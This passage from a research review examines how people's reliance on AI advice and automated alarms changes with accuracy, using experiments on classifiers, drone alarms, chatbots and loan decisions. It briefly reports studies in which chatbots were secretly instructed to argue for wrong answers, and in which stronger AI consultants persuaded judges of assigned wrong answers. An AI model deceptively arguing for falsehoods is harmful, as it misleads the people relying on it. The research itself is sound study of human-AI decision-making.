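The way an AI presents its advice can also change how reliance responds to accuracy. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people classified photographs on their own before they saw the AI's advice. For about half of them, darker shading marked the categories in which the AI was more confident. The shading raised the odds of switching answers by 56% with the least accurate classifier and 41% with the middle one, but lowered them by 30% with the most accurate.

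The shading led people to rely more on poor advice and less on good advice. Yet it lowered final accuracy only with the worst classifier and raised it slightly with the best, perhaps because the best classifier's confidence more reliably indicated when it was right. Average reliance is therefore not enough to predict how a design change will affect errors.

### Evidence from alarms

Research on alarms and other diagnostic aids covers more levels of accuracy than research on AI advice. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. These studies often let people check the aid against other information, such as a camera image, so Schuler distinguished between following the aid without checking and following it after a check.

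The share of cases in which people followed the aid blindly rose by 0.57 percentage points for each additional point of overall accuracy, based on 105 measurements from 12 papers. The slope was 0.74 for alarms and 0.89 for silences, where the aid indicates that nothing is wrong, but this difference could easily be due to chance. People also checked alarms and silences less often as these became more accurate, though only a handful of papers measured this.

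The slope shows whether reliance rises fast enough to outweigh the aid's improvement. A slope below 1 doesn't mean that people adjusted too little, because the best response to an aid that is right 80% of the time may be to follow it every time, as in the email example.

Schuler also had 125 students act as drone operators in a simulation, watching for threats while using a joystick to keep a moving target on course. An aid reported whether each set of four images contained a threat, and students could open the images to check. Five groups of 25 received aids whose alarms were correct between 18% and 67% of the time. Nobody told them the figures, but they learned the outcome after each of 100 trials.

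| Alarms that were correct | Alarms followed blindly, first 25 trials | Alarms followed blindly, last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% | 6% |
| 33% | 32% | 18% |
| 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 57% | 30% | 53% |
| 67% | 34% | 54% |

At first, reliance had almost no relation to accuracy. By the last quarter of the experiment, it rose with each increase in accuracy, averaging about one point per point of accuracy over the whole range. Students with the worst alarms had learned to stop following them, while those with the best alarms had learned to follow them more. If the experiment had stopped after 25 trials, the results would have suggested that people hardly respond to accuracy.

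Acceptance of silences rose less steadily with accuracy. In the groups where 75%, 82%, 87%, 92% and 96% of silences were correct, students accepted 40%, 61%, 33%, 62% and 66% of them, respectively, without checking in the last quarter. The drop to 33% is more likely to be because that group happened to contain more careful people than because accuracy was higher. The same group had accepted only 17% of silences in the first quarter, when students had little experience of the aid, compared with 29% to 47% in the other groups.

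### Depending on aids that are too unreliable

People can keep using an aid that is too unreliable to help them. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold for a useful aid at about 75% reliability, and Wickens and Dixon put it at about 70%, based on a regression. Wickens and Colcombe also note that people with a highly reliable aid do better than they would alone, but worse than if they always followed it. People thus rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones, as they would if their reliance didn't change with accuracy.

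Schuler cites a similar result from Bartlett and McCarley, who gave people aids that were between 60% and 96% reliable. The better aids improved performance more, but people came closer to getting the full benefit from the worse ones.

Some apparent over-reliance on poor aids is sensible because people doing two tasks have limited attention. In Schuler's experiment, each check lowered students' joystick score by about 4 points, while a correct decision about a threat earned at most 5. Someone who accepts a mediocre aid's verdict without checking may therefore be less accurate on one task but do better overall. But students who blindly followed 26% of alarms when only 18% were correct would have scored better by ignoring the alarms, and most students later learned to do so.

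People who can overrule an AI may still follow a bad one. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite an experiment by Tse and colleagues in which giving people more freedom over the final decision led them to rely too much on algorithms, even poor ones.

Relying heavily on poor systems makes decisions less accurate, but it also makes a peak in the middle less likely, as the loan example showed.

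### When reliance falls

In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback relied more on a chatbot that was always wrong than on one that was always right. This is the clearest case of people relying less on a more accurate AI. Reliance can therefore fall as accuracy rises when people judge advice only by how convincing it sounds.

Reliance can also seem to fall as accuracy rises, because overall accuracy combines the accuracy of an aid's alarms with the accuracy of its silences. In Schuler's experiment, the aid's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 70% across the five groups, but the share of silences that students accepted blindly in the last quarter fell from 66% to 40%. The groups whose aid was more accurate overall also faced more threats, so silences were less often correct, and students sensibly accepted fewer of them blindly.

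"Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, and note that people penalise an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for the same mistake. Later evidence is mixed. Fu and Hanaki describe experiments in which people gave more weight to algorithms than to other people's judgement, particularly on tasks that seemed objective. Aversion also weakened when people could make small adjustments to the algorithm's advice.

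If people did abandon a tool at its first visible error, reliance would rise very steeply near perfect accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people each use a tool 100 times and drop it as soon as it errs. On average, about 6 would still be using it if it was 95% accurate, 366 if it was 99% accurate, and 905 if it was 99.9% accurate. If the tool was already more accurate than the people weighing its advice, this steep rise would not cause a peak in harm. The harm would come from people giving up a good tool too early.

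People in the diagram experiment showed little sign of such a strong reaction, since they still bid 21 cents for a tool that had failed five times out of ten. But every participant saw at least one failure, so the experiment could not show whether bids drop sharply after the first failure. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than everyone else after five failures on easy diagrams.

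People's reliance on an aid may fall faster than it rises. Schuler describes a simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people identified vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. People slowly used the aid more as it improved, but their use fell by a larger amount when it got worse. Reliance can therefore differ at the same level of accuracy, depending on whether the aid has been getting better or worse.

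### When reliance jumps

A single person's reliance can change much more abruptly than the average does. Schuler reports experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct. When people had no way to check the alarms, most settled on following or ignoring nearly all of them. They consistently ignored alarms only when half or fewer were correct. When people could check, this all-or-nothing behaviour mostly disappeared, except with the least reliable alarms.

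A sudden jump in reliance as accuracy rises can be the best response. Checking lowered scores so much in Schuler's own experiment that students would have scored highest by ignoring all alarms when fewer than half were correct and following them all when more than half were. Their average behaviour moved towards this pattern. In the last quarter, the largest increase in blind following, from 29% to 53%, was between the groups whose alarms were correct 46% and 57% of the time.

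That jump may have produced a peak in errors. Schuler reports how often students followed, ignored and checked alarms. If checking always revealed the truth, those rates mean that students made the wrong decision on 11%, 21%, 18%, 27% and 19% of alarms in the last quarter, in order of rising alarm accuracy. The 27% error rate was in the group whose alarms were correct 57% of the time.

This pattern could also have a cause other than complacency. An alarm that is correct 18% of the time is easy to use well, because ignoring it is usually right. When an alarm is correct about half the time, following it and ignoring it both lead to many errors, so even a rational person who couldn't check would do worst at that accuracy. The groups were also small, and threats were present in anywhere from 10% to 50% of trials. Still, the results show that a peak is possible with real people who get feedback.

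Reliance can also rise steeply with accuracy without causing a peak in overlooked hazards. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people's acceptance of an aid's silence without checking fell by about 25% when the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%. For alarms, the same effect required a drop from 90% to 70%. People were therefore much less careful when silences were five points more accurate, but the number of hidden hazards was also lower, at 2 per 100 silences instead of 7. If people accept three-quarters as many of the less accurate silences without checking, and a check always finds the hazard, they still overlook more than twice as many hazards with the less accurate aid.

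### Direction, steepness and smoothness

Reliance usually rises with accuracy, as it did in the experiments with diagrams, photographs and alarms, and in the combined results of 22 studies. The main exceptions are when people get no feedback, or when the stated accuracy is too close to what they expected to change their behaviour.

How steeply reliance rises depends heavily on how people learn about the AI's accuracy. The table puts four results on a common scale, although they measure different kinds of reliance. For the diagram experiment, reliance is the bid as a percentage of the 50-cent prize.

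| Source | How people learned the accuracy | Measure | Rise per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A stated figure | Agreement | About 0.2 points |
| Anthis and colleagues | Ten examples | Bid | 0.3 points |
| Schuler, combined studies | Mixed | Blind following | 0.57 points |
| Schuler, last 25 trials | At least 75 trials with feedback | Blind following of alarms | About 1 point |

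Most of these slopes are too shallow to make a better AI cause more errors, unless reliance starts very low. When an AI is 30 points less accurate than the person, the advice formula implies that improving it increases errors only if reliance grows by more than about 3% of its current level for each point of accuracy. In the combined studies, people blindly followed the aid in 57% of cases on average, so a rise of 0.57 points per point of accuracy is growth of only 1%. But in the last quarter of Schuler's experiment, blind following tripled from 6% to 18% as alarm accuracy rose by 15 points, because students had learned to ignore the worst alarms. Growth that fast could cause a peak in errors for people weighing advice. Good feedback therefore reduces the harm from bad systems but leaves more room for reliance to rise sharply as they improve.

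The evidence that reliance rises smoothly with accuracy is weaker. Average reliance rises fairly gradually, but many individuals switch between ignoring an aid and following it. Most experiments also compare only two to five levels of accuracy, and a straight line fitted to group averages, like Schuler's, can't show a jump.

Differences between people lower the peak in the average error rate but don't necessarily remove it. Suppose four loan officers are each right 80% of the time alone, and start following an AI in every case once its accuracy reaches 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% respectively. Their average error rate is 20% when the AI is 50% accurate, 25% when it is 60% or 70% accurate, 20% at 80% and 10% at 90%. The average rises by only 5 points, but the error rate of the first officer to switch doubles from 20% to 40%.

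## Telling correct advice from incorrect advice

Two people who follow an AI equally often can have very different error rates, depending on which advice they reject. In the earlier example from Jakubik and colleagues, people who follow two-thirds of the advice of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time can have a final accuracy between 33.3% and 100%. Someone who followed a random two-thirds of the advice would average 56% on two-option decisions.

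In the general framework of Schoeffer and colleagues, people making two-option decisions can be more accurate than an AI only if most of their rejections are correct. They must therefore reject fewer than twice as many recommendations as the AI gets wrong. For an AI with accuracy *a*, this means following more than 2*a* − 1 of its recommendations, which is 40% if the AI is 70% accurate, 80% at 90% and 98% at 99%. Whether people who follow that many do beat the AI depends on how well they tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

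### Two ways to lose accuracy

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy they lose by following it in the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. **Reliance loss** is how much worse the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. **Discrimination loss** is the remaining gap between the person and the ideal decision-maker under that constraint.

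Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI on 60 questions and gets 84 right. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow it on 70, they would get 80 right. The real person also follows it on 70 but gets only 58 right, which is 26 fewer than the ideal. Four of those 26 are reliance loss (84 − 80), and 22 are discrimination loss (80 − 58). Advising this person to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss.

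A reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, using the same framework, showed a similar pattern. In the experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations had not helped. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the lost accuracy came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

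This analysis may exaggerate discrimination loss. Because every question is different, the main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know who was right on each one, which no real person could know. A more cautious calculation that grouped similar questions supported the same conclusions.

### How well people discriminate

In many experiments, people are only slightly better than chance at identifying bad advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Overriding therefore introduced more than twice as many errors as it fixed. Participants' final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on how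 the AI presented its advice, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always accepting it.

That record is still slightly better than chance. Three-quarters of the advice was correct, so random overrides would have introduced three errors for every one they fixed. Participants rejected 39% of the incorrect recommendations and 28% of the correct ones. A person who ignored the AI and judged about 56% of the prices correctly would show the same 11-point difference.

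On two-option decisions, overriding the AI's advice reduces errors only if people are more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to reject incorrect advice as correct advice, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. This ratio must exceed three when the AI is 75% accurate, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The participants' ratio was 1.4, below all three thresholds.

Giving people more information about the AI's advice can make them follow it more without making them more selective. The car-price AI used both photographs and technical specifications, and some participants saw a separate verdict based on each. They followed more of the correct advice than other participants (75% against 70%) but rejected less of the incorrect advice (36% against 42%). Agreement between the two verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more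 accurate when the verdicts agreed. In Jakubik and colleagues' pilot study of loan decisions, showing people the expected profit from each option also seemed to make them follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and argue for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

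In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% correctly when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and their overall confidence was 11.7 points higher than that of people without it.

The table shows how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. For the chatbot experiments, it covers only questions where people consulted the chatbot.

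| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 72.3% | 61.2% | 11.1 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Shaw and Nave, second, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, third, no feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
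| Shaw and Nave, third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last row shows that people can become much more selective. These participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. Compared with people who had no rewards or feedback, they followed more of the correct advice and rejected more than twice as much of the incorrect advice, though they still followed most of the incorrect advice. The experiment introduced rewards and feedback together, so it can't show which mattered more.

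People's own knowledge also limits how many AI errors they can catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with an AI on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer among people working without the AI was right on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. These figures imply that the majority answer was right on about 60% of the questions the AI got right, but only 29% of those it got wrong.

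Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI's main answer was correct and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The AI's second answer was sometimes correct, so this advice was more helpful than a single wrong answer. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more of the errors.

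Experts can do far better. In the quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of experienced players answered 42.8% of the questions correctly before they saw suggestions from two AIs. Picking one of those suggestions at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, but 81.7% of the teams' final answers were right. The teams rarely missed help (3.9%) or were misled (1.7%), but these rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers questions the teams initially got wrong and the second covers questions they initially got right.

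The players had several advantages over someone reviewing a chatbot's answer alone. They knew the subject matter, committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions, discussed the suggestions as a team and could see when the two AIs disagreed. The organisers also chose questions on which people and AIs tended to have different weaknesses. Practice also helped. When the AIs disagreed, teams chose the right suggestion 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% in later ones.

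### What there is to lose

As with the clerk's invoices, complacency can do harm only if people's checking was useful. If people start accepting everything a better AI tells them, they will make more errors than before only if the new AI is less accurate than they were with the old one's help.

The useful comparison is therefore between an AI's accuracy and the accuracy people reach with it. If people using a 70% accurate AI are right 80% of the time, switching to a 75% accurate AI and accepting all its advice would raise their error rate from 20% to 25%. If they are right only 70% of the time with the old AI, the same switch would lower their error rate from 30% to 25%.

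| Experiment | AI alone | People with the AI | Accuracy people added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | 51% | About 1 |
| Shaw and Nave, third, rewards and feedback | About 50% | 63% | About 13 |
| Xu and colleagues, best combination on all questions | 68.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | 59.4% | 81.7% | 22.3 |

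In three of the five rows, people's judgment of the advice added almost nothing or made the result worse. Participants in the car experiment would have made fewer errors if they had not judged the advice at all. In the first chatbot experiment, people did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer from a chatbot that was right 55% of the time.

The fourth row is different because nobody reviewed the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues combined separate human and AI answers by using the AI's answer unless its confidence was low. This gained only 0.4 points, partly because the AI's confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right. Even choosing perfectly between the two answers would have gained only 8.9 points, so an AI that was nine points more accurate would have fully made up for losing the human answers.

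The quiz teams had much more to lose. If they had started accepting every answer from an AI that was right 75% of the time, their error rate would have risen from 18.3% to 25%, even though that AI was more accurate than the ones they had. Accepting every answer would have lowered their error rate only if the AI was right more than 81.7% of the time. The participants who received rewards and feedback would also have done worse by blindly following a 60% accurate chatbot. A dangerous middle range is therefore most plausible where people are good at catching AI errors.

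The chatbot experiments also allow a rough estimate of how people's error rate would change as the AI improved. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 39.5 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. If their accuracy in each case stayed the same, each 10-point rise in the chatbot's accuracy would cut their error rate by about four points. They would do better with the chatbot than without it once it was right 36% of the time. But Shaw and Nave didn't test chatbots of different overall accuracy, and people who used a more accurate one for longer might follow it more often.

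Errors can still peak when people are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The abrupt loan officer could not tell them apart at all, but their errors peaked because they began to rely on the AI too early. Weak discrimination means only that people have little useful checking to lose through complacency.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to spot

The miss rate can rise even if people check as carefully as before, because a larger share of a better AI's errors may be hard to spot. Suppose an AI translates 1,000 sentences. It garbles 60 and translates another 40 fluently but incorrectly. An editor who catches 90% of the garbled sentences and 10% of the fluent errors misses 42 of the 100 errors. A better version garbles 10 sentences and makes 30 fluent errors. The same editor misses 28 of those 40 errors, so the miss rate rises from 42% to 70%.

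This alone does not cause a peak, because the number of wrong sentences that get past the editor has fallen from 42 to 28. If an improvement only removes errors, and the editor checks just as well as before, the final number of errors can't rise, even if the obvious errors are removed first.

A peak becomes possible if the better AI makes new errors that are harder to see. Suppose a third version makes 10 garbled errors and 60 fluent ones, perhaps because it now turns difficult sentences into plausible prose instead of nonsense. That is 70 errors instead of the original 100, but the editor misses 55 instead of 42. The final translation is therefore worse, even though the AI is more accurate and the editor is just as careful.

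Which of these patterns is more realistic depends on how the errors of better models differ from those of weaker ones. There is some reason to expect better models' errors to be harder to spot. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI's wrong answers were mostly on questions that people also got wrong. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, the chatbot made the same mistakes that people naturally make, and most people who consulted it accepted them. If improvements mainly remove errors that people would have noticed, a growing share of the remaining errors will be mistakes that people would make themselves.

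But better models also make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people with 18 models on short problems. The models almost always solved logical deduction problems, on which people did worst. Their weakest areas included counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest for people. Someone who looked at the image would have a good chance of catching such a mistake. This fits Cook's expectation that AI failures get stranger as they get rarer, though strange failures should often be easier to notice.

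The problems in *Humanity's First Exam* are not a fair sample of the errors people encounter, because its authors wrote them to make models fail and removed those that most people could not solve. Neither this comparison nor the one by Xu and colleagues directly measures how well people spot errors in a finished answer. Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. For others, such as summarizing a long report, a wrong answer may look fine to anyone who hasn't read the report.

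A direct test would give the same reviewers unlabeled output from a weaker and a stronger model, with the same number of errors in each set. If the reviewers missed more of the stronger model's errors, the cause would be the errors themselves rather than their rarity or the model's reputation. Researchers would then need to count how many hard-to-spot errors each model makes per 1,000 answers to find out whether the danger peaks in a middle range of accuracy.

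## The argument that errors fall steadily as accuracy rises

People are often poor at telling good advice from bad, but a better AI could still lead to fewer wrong decisions at every step. The argument for a steady fall has three premises:

1. People rely on an AI more as it becomes more accurate, or at least no less.
2. Their reliance grows gradually, without a jump while the AI is still less accurate than they are.
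3. Their own checking does not decline faster than the AI's errors disappear.

Suppose all three premises are true of someone who weighs advice. While the AI is less accurate than the person, each improvement in its advice prevents more errors than the small increase in reliance adds. Once the AI is more accurate than the person, better advice and greater reliance both reduce errors. For someone who reviews finished output, the premise about checking is enough to show that errors fall steadily, because the final error rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses.

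Each premise rules out a different way for errors to peak. If reliance never falls, nobody abandons a good AI because its rare mistakes look absurd. If reliance grows gradually, nobody behaves like the abrupt loan officer, who nearly ignored a 50% accurate AI but almost always followed a 70% accurate one. If checking keeps pace, nobody behaves like Arbital's driver, who stops watching the road and gets out of practice. The premise about checking also rules out the case where a new AI's errors are harder to see, so that even a careful reviewer misses a larger share of them.

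### How well the premises hold

There is fairly strong evidence that reliance does not fall as accuracy rises. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, conclude from research on diagnostic aids that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. In an earlier experiment they describe, students steering simulated ships followed an aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites studies in which people depended on an aid just as much after its reliability changed. Constant reliance is enough for the argument, because errors then fall in a straight line as accuracy rises. The main exception is people who never learn whether the advice was right, like some participants in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues.

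The less people rely on an inaccurate AI, the more gradually their reliance must grow for errors to fall steadily as it improves. Suppose a loan officer who is right 80% of the time alone ignores an AI that is right 50% of the time. The officer's reliance then grows by one percentage point for each point the AI gains in accuracy, the average slope for alarms by the end of Schuler's experiment. The officer's error rate rises from 20% to just over 22% when the AI reaches 65% accuracy, and returns to 20% when the AI reaches 80%. If the officer had followed the AI in more than 30% of cases when it was 50% accurate, errors would have fallen from the start. Gradual growth in reliance can therefore still cause a peak in errors if people almost ignore the AI at first, but the peak in this example is small.

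People's trust in an AI can change more sharply than their reliance on it. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected dependence. A sudden change in trust is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in reliance.

The premise about checking is the weakest because it has to hold at every level of accuracy, including levels far above the person's own, and researchers have measured checking much less often than reliance. Schuler's combined studies include only 21 measurements of how often people checked alarms and 20 for silences. For each additional point of accuracy, the share of alarms that people checked fell by 0.52 points and the share of silences fell by 0.90 points.

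Even with the steeper of these declines in checking, errors would still fall as accuracy rises. On average, people checked 35% of silences. If they did so when 80% of silences were correct, and the aid then improved to 90%, checking would fall to 26%, while the hazards the aid missed would fall from 20 to 10 per 100 silences. If a check always finds the hazard and people accept every silence they don't check, they would overlook 13 hazards before the improvement and about 7 after it. Even if they stopped checking altogether after the improvement, they would overlook 10, which is fewer than the original 13.

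Some evidence suggests that people become less critical of better systems. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants who received more detailed explanations were somewhat less likely to reject bad advice from the more reliable system than from the less reliable one. The argument is most doubtful at very high accuracy, where people may stop noticing rare failures or reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

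### When more than accuracy changes

The argument also assumes that nothing else about the AI gets worse as its accuracy improves. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people each received advice from one of five AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People's final accuracy with these four ranged from 67% to 78%, and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people who used it also reached 78%.

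Replacing the 55% accurate AI with the least helpful 66% accurate one would therefore raise the error rate from 22% to 33%. Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a company that compared the two by accuracy alone would probably choose the wrong one.

A more capable AI can also be more persuasive when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI consultant argued for an answer the experimenters assigned it, whether or not that answer was correct. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the stronger consultants were not assigned correct answers more often. But studies of "better" AI need to separate accuracy from persuasiveness.

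### The 70% crossover

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tested the link between reliability and final performance by combining 35 data points from 20 studies of diagnostic aids. According to Schuler's summary, they used people's performance without an aid as the baseline. The benefit of an aid rose linearly with its reliability, which accounted for 41% of the variation in their model. Aids less than about 70% reliable made people's diagnoses worse than having no aid.

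This crossover at 70% compares people who have an aid with people who don't, so it is not an interior peak in errors. At such a peak, people would do worse with one aid than with a less accurate one. A loan officer who is right 80% of the time alone and follows any AI in half of all cases illustrates the difference.

| Officer's situation | Final error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20% |
| 60% accurate AI | 30% |
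| 70% accurate AI | 25% |
| 80% accurate AI | 20% |
| 90% accurate AI | 15% |

Every improvement in the AI reduces the officer's errors, yet the two weakest versions are worse than none.

The table can also be read from top to bottom as the history of a bank that bought a poor AI and kept upgrading it. The bank's error rate rose from 20% to 30% when the officer went from following no AI to following a bad one half the time, then fell to 15% as the AI improved. The bank should have waited for a better AI, but this pattern is not a true interior peak, because none of the upgrades increased errors.

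The crossover also depends on how accurate people are without the AI, so it won't always be at 70%. If people can't tell good advice from bad, the crossover comes where the AI is as accurate as they are, however much they rely on it. It comes earlier if they can pick out some of the good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first chatbot experiment, the estimated crossover was about ten percentage points below people's own accuracy. A single figure for 20 studies is therefore an average over tasks of different difficulty.

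The crossover would be evidence of a peak if people ignored very bad aids. The error rate would then be at the unaided level with a useless aid, above it with a mediocre one, and below it with a good one. Students in Schuler's experiment partly learned to ignore bad alarms. By the last 25 trials, those with the worst alarms ignored 36% of them, up from 8% at the start, and checked most of the rest. But Wickens and Colcombe note that people often keep depending on aids that are too unreliable to help them, and if they do, the error rate is already high at the lowest levels of accuracy.

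This dependence has several plausible explanations. Wickens and Dixon compared a poor aid to a "concrete life preserver", which people cling to even when they would do better without it. They also found that people with unreliable aids protected their performance on their other task, so some of the lost accuracy may have been a worthwhile trade-off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people think of the work as teamwork, so they follow at least some of the advice and try to contribute themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, point to self-confidence. People who underestimate their own ability will defer too much to a very poor AI, while overconfident people will overrule a very accurate one.

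### Gains over working alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much larger body of evidence, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that this shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

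The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, the latter by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone.

The shortfall of 0.54 means that people failed to get the full benefit of a good AI, because they overruled it too often or in the wrong cases, not that a better AI led to more errors. The gains over people alone are the relevant figures for whether errors fall steadily. They were larger when the AI was stronger than the people (0.74) than when it was weaker (0.46), as the argument predicts. But the comparison has only two broad groups, which contain different tasks, so it can't reveal a peak in errors within either.

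The meta-analysis also cannot show how final error depends on AI accuracy, because the same accuracy can produce very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Final error was therefore 31% for the reviews and 10% for the birds. A graph that pooled such tasks would partly show how hard each task was for people.

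Complacency could also do more harm in the bird task. Accepting every answer from an 85% accurate AI would have raised people's error rate from 10% to 15%, whereas the people who judged hotel reviews were already doing worse than the AI alone.

When the AI was better than people, people and AI together generally did worse than the AI alone, so the hotel reviews seem more typical of such tasks. Complacency is therefore less likely to cause a peak in errors in those tasks, at least on average. But individuals vary. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. Only those 24 could have lost accuracy by accepting everything from a slightly better AI.

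The meta-analysis provides little evidence about the premise on checking for people who review finished work, the group for whom it matters most. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving input from an AI, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Only about 10% came from tasks in which people created something, such as text or images.

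### Several levels of accuracy in one task

The most direct test gives people the same task with at least three AIs of different accuracy. In the photograph experiments by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, final error fell with each step up in the classifier's accuracy. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis in psychology, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People separated signals from noise better with the 85% and 96% aids than with the 60% aid, so there was no dangerous middle level among the three.

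An experiment on baggage screening had a more mixed result. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search X-ray images for knives, guns and other forbidden items using a system that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The students knew how reliable it was. Zhou measured their sensitivity, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones.

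With a plain alarm that labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", sensitivity rose steadily with reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 to 2.8. With a graded alarm that added two less confident messages, sensitivity was highest at 80% reliability and lowest at 90%, where it was 1.87, well below the system's own score of 2.56. If that drop is real and people follow a perfect system, performance must recover between 90% and 100%, so errors would peak at some point below 100% reliability.

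The drop could easily be due to chance, because only six students worked at each level of reliability. The difference between the two alarms at 90% is harder to attribute to chance, because the same six students used both. It suggests the way a system presents its advice can cancel out the benefit of higher accuracy.

Schuler's drone experiment had five levels of accuracy. At first sight, errors seem to peak partway through the range, because students' total scores were lowest with the aids that were 66% and 68% accurate overall. The error rates in the table combine students' accuracy after alarms and after silences in the last 25 trials, weighted by how often each aid sounded an alarm.

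| Aid's overall accuracy | Trials with a threat | Students' final error | Error from always answering "no threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 64% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 66% | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| 68% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

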